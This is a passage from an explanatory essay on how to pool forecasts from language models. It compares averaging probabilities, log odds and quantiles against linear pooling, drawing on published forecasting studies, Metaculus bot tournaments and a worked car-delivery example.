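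The argument for averaging log odds is that an extreme forecast may reflect strong evidence. If one forecaster gives 10% and another gives 0.1%, averaging probabilities gives 5.05% and averaging log odds gives 1.0%. If the second forecast falls to 0.01%, the average probability barely changes, but the log-odds average falls to 0.3%. A commenter on the essay simulated calibrated experts who all follow the same developing story but stop watching at random times. Experts who watch longer tend to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities.

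Another commenter imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and one says one in 10, so the average probability is one in 100, which is far too high. But in a different case, the odd one out might be the only person who looked up the answer, and we can't tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone.

Neither average can go beyond the most extreme individual forecast, though sometimes the right answer does. If two experts start from 50% and independent evidence moves each to 25%, someone with both pieces of evidence should say 10%. *Extremizing* roughly corrects for this by multiplying the pooled log odds by a number above 1, which pushes the forecast away from 50%.

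### Repeated runs of one forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. For each question, ten copies of a language-model agent search the news independently and each give a probability. The researchers tested ways of pooling them on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions from prediction markets and public data. They used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better:

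| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average probability of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Average log odds, extremized | 0.1085 |
| Average probability, extremized | 0.1076 |

Averaging ten runs reduced the score by 3.6%, and using the trimmed average or the median instead made almost no difference. Extremizing the average with a multiplier of √3 (about 1.73), which turns a pooled 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%, reduced the score by another 5.6%. Extremizing helps because language models hedge towards 50%, as Alur and colleagues found. When the researchers instead fitted the multiplier to an older set of questions, the score was 0.1104, worse than with the fixed value.

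The gain from more runs follows a simple formula. If s² is the variance between runs on the same question, the expected score for n runs is

Brier(n) = Brier(∞) + s²/n

The scores for one and ten runs imply that s² is about 0.0047 and Brier(∞) about 0.1135. Averaging five runs should therefore give a score of about 0.1145, achieving 80% of the possible improvement. This fits the results on a second set of 1,610 prediction-market questions, where the score improved sharply up to five runs and only modestly from five to fifteen. The formula also implies that about 96% of a single run's squared error is common to all runs, so averaging cannot remove it.

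More evidence can reduce that common error. A language model that only read the ten forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor agent that could run new searches to settle disagreements scored better, at 0.1125. The system used the supervisor's revised forecast only when the supervisor reported high confidence in it, and otherwise kept the average.

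Adding a different source can improve a forecast even if that source is less accurate. On the prediction-market questions, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111 (lower is better), but a weighted average that gave the system about one third of the weight scored 0.106.

### Pooling different models

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. They took the ForecastBench forecasts of 70 language-model forecasters and formed 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In each group, they pooled pairs of models that were individually worse than the best one, for 1,121 pairs in total:

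| Rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the best model | Pairs that did so | Pairs better than or equal to both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Average log odds | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Learned weights on probabilities | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned weights on log odds | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |

With equal weights, averaging probabilities and averaging log odds performed about equally well. Averaging probabilities matched the best model slightly more often, but averaging log odds came within 5% of the best model's score slightly more often.

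Unlike the weights in an ordinary pool, those in the learned rules don't have to sum to one. When a rule combines probabilities, weights that sum to less than one lower every forecast, which helps if the models' probabilities tend to be too high. When it combines log odds, weights that sum to more than one make the forecast more extreme. Learning the weights therefore corrects bias as well as dividing influence between the models, although Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating single models couldn't generally explain the gains.

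The 11 of 16 figure overstates what a user could expect. Each group had about 70 pairs and counted as a success if any pair matched the best model on the test questions. The 28% figure is a better guide for someone who has to pick a pair beforehand. The researchers also split the questions at random instead of by date, so closely related questions could appear in both the training and the test data.

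Adding more models helped little. With learned weights on probabilities, 11 groups succeeded with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

### How well language models state numerical ranges

For numerical questions, the models' quantiles can be averaged, and whether to do this or mix their probabilities depends partly on whether the individual models' ranges are wide enough. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as how large the year's silver shortage would be. The models could search a fixed collection of earlier articles.

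Every model was overconfident. The best model's 90% intervals (Gemini 3.1 Pro) contained 79.1% of the outcomes, and the worst model's (DeepSeek v3.2) contained only 61.5%. If errors are normal, the standard deviations implied by these intervals are about 76% and 53% of what they should be. Newer models from the same company generally did better, so the latest ones may be less overconfident.

The models did worst on large numbers. Most models' intervals covered more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Asking for a specific confidence level improved coverage. GPT-5.4's intervals covered 75% of outcomes when it was asked for 90% intervals and 68% when it wasn't given a level. The models widened their intervals when their central estimates were less accurate, but not enough.

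Language models therefore seem to need opposite corrections for the two kinds of question. Their yes-or-no forecasts are too close to 50%, while their numerical ranges are too narrow.

### Combining evidence instead of forecasts

Forecasts from AI systems often come with the documents behind them, so one can combine the evidence directly. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that shows a language model one piece of evidence at a time. For a numerical question, the model extracts the value μᵢ that the evidence points to. A fixed table then sets the standard deviation σᵢ according to the type, source and age of the evidence, so the method doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence. The standard deviation starts at 8% of the item's scale for a direct measurement, 18% for an indirect signal and 45% for background information.

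The method starts from a normal prior with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, based on past values of the quantity where they exist. Bayes' rule gives a normal distribution with

1/σ² = 1/σ₀² + Σ 1/σᵢ² and μ = σ² × (μ₀/σ₀² + Σ μᵢ/σᵢ²)

and the system reports its quantiles. This is like a log pool in which every weight is one, so each new item makes the result narrower, even if the items disagree. If A and B from the running example were two pieces of evidence and the prior were very wide, the result would have mean 2 and variance 0.5, half that of the quantile average.

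That is right for independent evidence but badly wrong when two articles repeat the same report. The method therefore groups items by original source and keeps one from each group. In a test on 60 tasks, leaving out this step raised the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 8.8 to 15.8 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with a single prompt that contained all the evidence. On the 52 numerical tasks, the method improved a normalized version of CRPS for all five language models tested, but by different amounts. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 0.541 to 0.020, while DeepSeek-V3.2's fell only from 0.259 to 0.258. Part of the gain may come from the prior, which the single prompt didn't include.

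They also tried a linear pool on the 60 tasks. The Brier score was 0.206 for the full method, 0.239 for the linear pool and 0.269 for the single prompt. But this score covers only the tasks with a fixed set of answers, and the comparison didn't include quantile averaging.

### How Metaculus and its bots pool numbers

Metaculus is a forecasting platform that also runs tournaments for AI forecasters, or bots. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus pooled the forecasts of each team's bots by taking the median for yes-or-no questions and a mixture of the bots' distributions for numerical ones. It pools its human users' forecasts the same way but gives recent forecasts more weight. Each user can build a numerical forecast from up to five weighted components, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*, so even one user's distribution can have several peaks.

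A mixture suits the way Metaculus scores numerical forecasts. According to its *Scores FAQ*, the score depends on the logarithm of the density at the outcome, after Metaculus adds a small constant density to prevent extreme scores. As shown earlier, a mixture's logarithmic loss is never worse than the average of its members' losses, while a quantile average's can be.

GreeneiBot2, the bot that won in spring 2026, builds a full CDF for each numerical question and combines several runs, but the pooling rule isn't given in its public description. The best open-source bot, nostreambot, which finished 11th, takes the median of forecasts from several companies' models by default. For numerical forecasts, it draws a smooth curve through the quantiles. Metaculus runs its own bots five times per question with the same prompt and submits an aggregate.

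The team of the ten best bots did almost as well as a team of ten professional forecasters. The bots scored 3.5 points per question higher on the 21 continuous numerical questions and 2.5 points lower on the 63 yes-or-no questions. The samples are small, and both teams used the same pooling rules, so the comparison does not show which rule is better. Teams of 2 to 10 bots performed similarly, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined.

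Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of linear pooling and quantile averaging on language models' numerical forecasts.

### Repeated runs, different models and different evidence

Without such a comparison, the best guide is why the forecasts differ. If one model answers the same prompt with the same documents several times, the differences are sampling noise, which normally favours quantile averaging. The choice is less clear for agents that do their own searches, because one run may find a key article that the others miss. Different models may also rely on different assumptions or evidence, which favours the linear pool.

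Overconfidence weakens the case for quantile averaging even for repeated runs. In the simple model of overconfident members used earlier, suppose ten members each state 58% of the variance they should, as the best model in *QuantSightBench* roughly did. The table shows each pool's variance as a share of its actual mean squared error, so 100% is the right width:

| Correlation of errors | Quantile average | Linear pool |
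|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 60% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 105% | 187% |

The correlation of 0.96 comes from repeated runs of the AIA Forecaster, where about 96% of the squared error was common to all runs. Those were yes-or-no questions, so the figure for numerical ones may differ. At this correlation, the two pools are almost the same and both are much too narrow, so the usual objection to mixing copies, that it adds unnecessary width, does not apply. Past outcomes can show how much to widen the pool. In this example, the quantile average's standard deviation should be about 29% larger.

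For different models, the choice of pooling method depends on how correlated their errors are. At a correlation of 0.8, the linear pool has nearly the right width, but at 0.5 it is much too wide and the quantile average is about right. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Aitchison and colleagues, which found that the forecasts of leading models can be highly correlated. Unpredictable events also push the errors of all forecasts in the same direction, which raises their correlation. Both are reasons to use the linear pool until there are enough outcomes to measure the correlation.

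### A worked example with three forecasts

Suppose three AI forecasters estimate how many thousand cars a company will deliver next quarter. A supplier needs to know the chance that deliveries will exceed 420,000, because it would then run out of parts. The first three rows show the forecasts, and the others show the pools with equal weights:

| | 10% quantile | 50% quantile | 90% quantile | Chance above 420 |
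|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 340 | 360 | 380 | 0.01% |
| Forecaster 2 | 350 | 370 | 390 | 0.07% |
| Forecaster 3 | 420 | 450 | 480 | 90% |
| Quantile average | 370 | 393 | 417 | 7% |
| Linear pool | 348 | 376 | 462 | 30% |

The last column and the linear pool's quantiles assume that each forecast is normal, which fits all three because their outer quantiles are equally far from the median. But the main difference between the rules doesn't depend on this assumption. Forecaster 3's 10% quantile is 420, so it gives a 90% chance of exceeding that value. The other two have 90% quantiles below 420, so each gives at most a 10% chance. The linear pool averages these chances, so it gives between 30% and 37%. The quantile average has a 90% quantile of 417, so it gives at most 10%.

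Both pools have a mean of about 393, but they assign very different probabilities to values near it. The quantile average gives a 50% chance that the value is between 390 and 420, while the linear pool gives 7%. None of the forecasters gives that range more than about 10%.

If all three forecasts come from runs of one model on the same documents, the third is probably a random error or a misreading, such as taking a figure from the wrong quarter. More runs would show how often such a forecast occurs. If one run in twenty produces one, a linear pool of many runs would give about a 4.5% chance of exceeding 420.

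If forecasters 1 and 2 are runs of one model and forecaster 3 is a different model, pooling in two stages makes more sense. Averaging the quantiles of the first two gives 345, 365 and 385. Mixing the result equally with forecaster 3 gives a 45% chance of exceeding 420, compared with 30% in the linear pool, because the first model no longer counts twice.

If forecaster 3 instead found something the others didn't, such as a report of a large new order, the supplier should check the report and share it with all three before pooling. If the report is true, the other two forecasts should rise, and if it is false, forecaster 3's should fall. Either way, the choice of pool will probably matter less.
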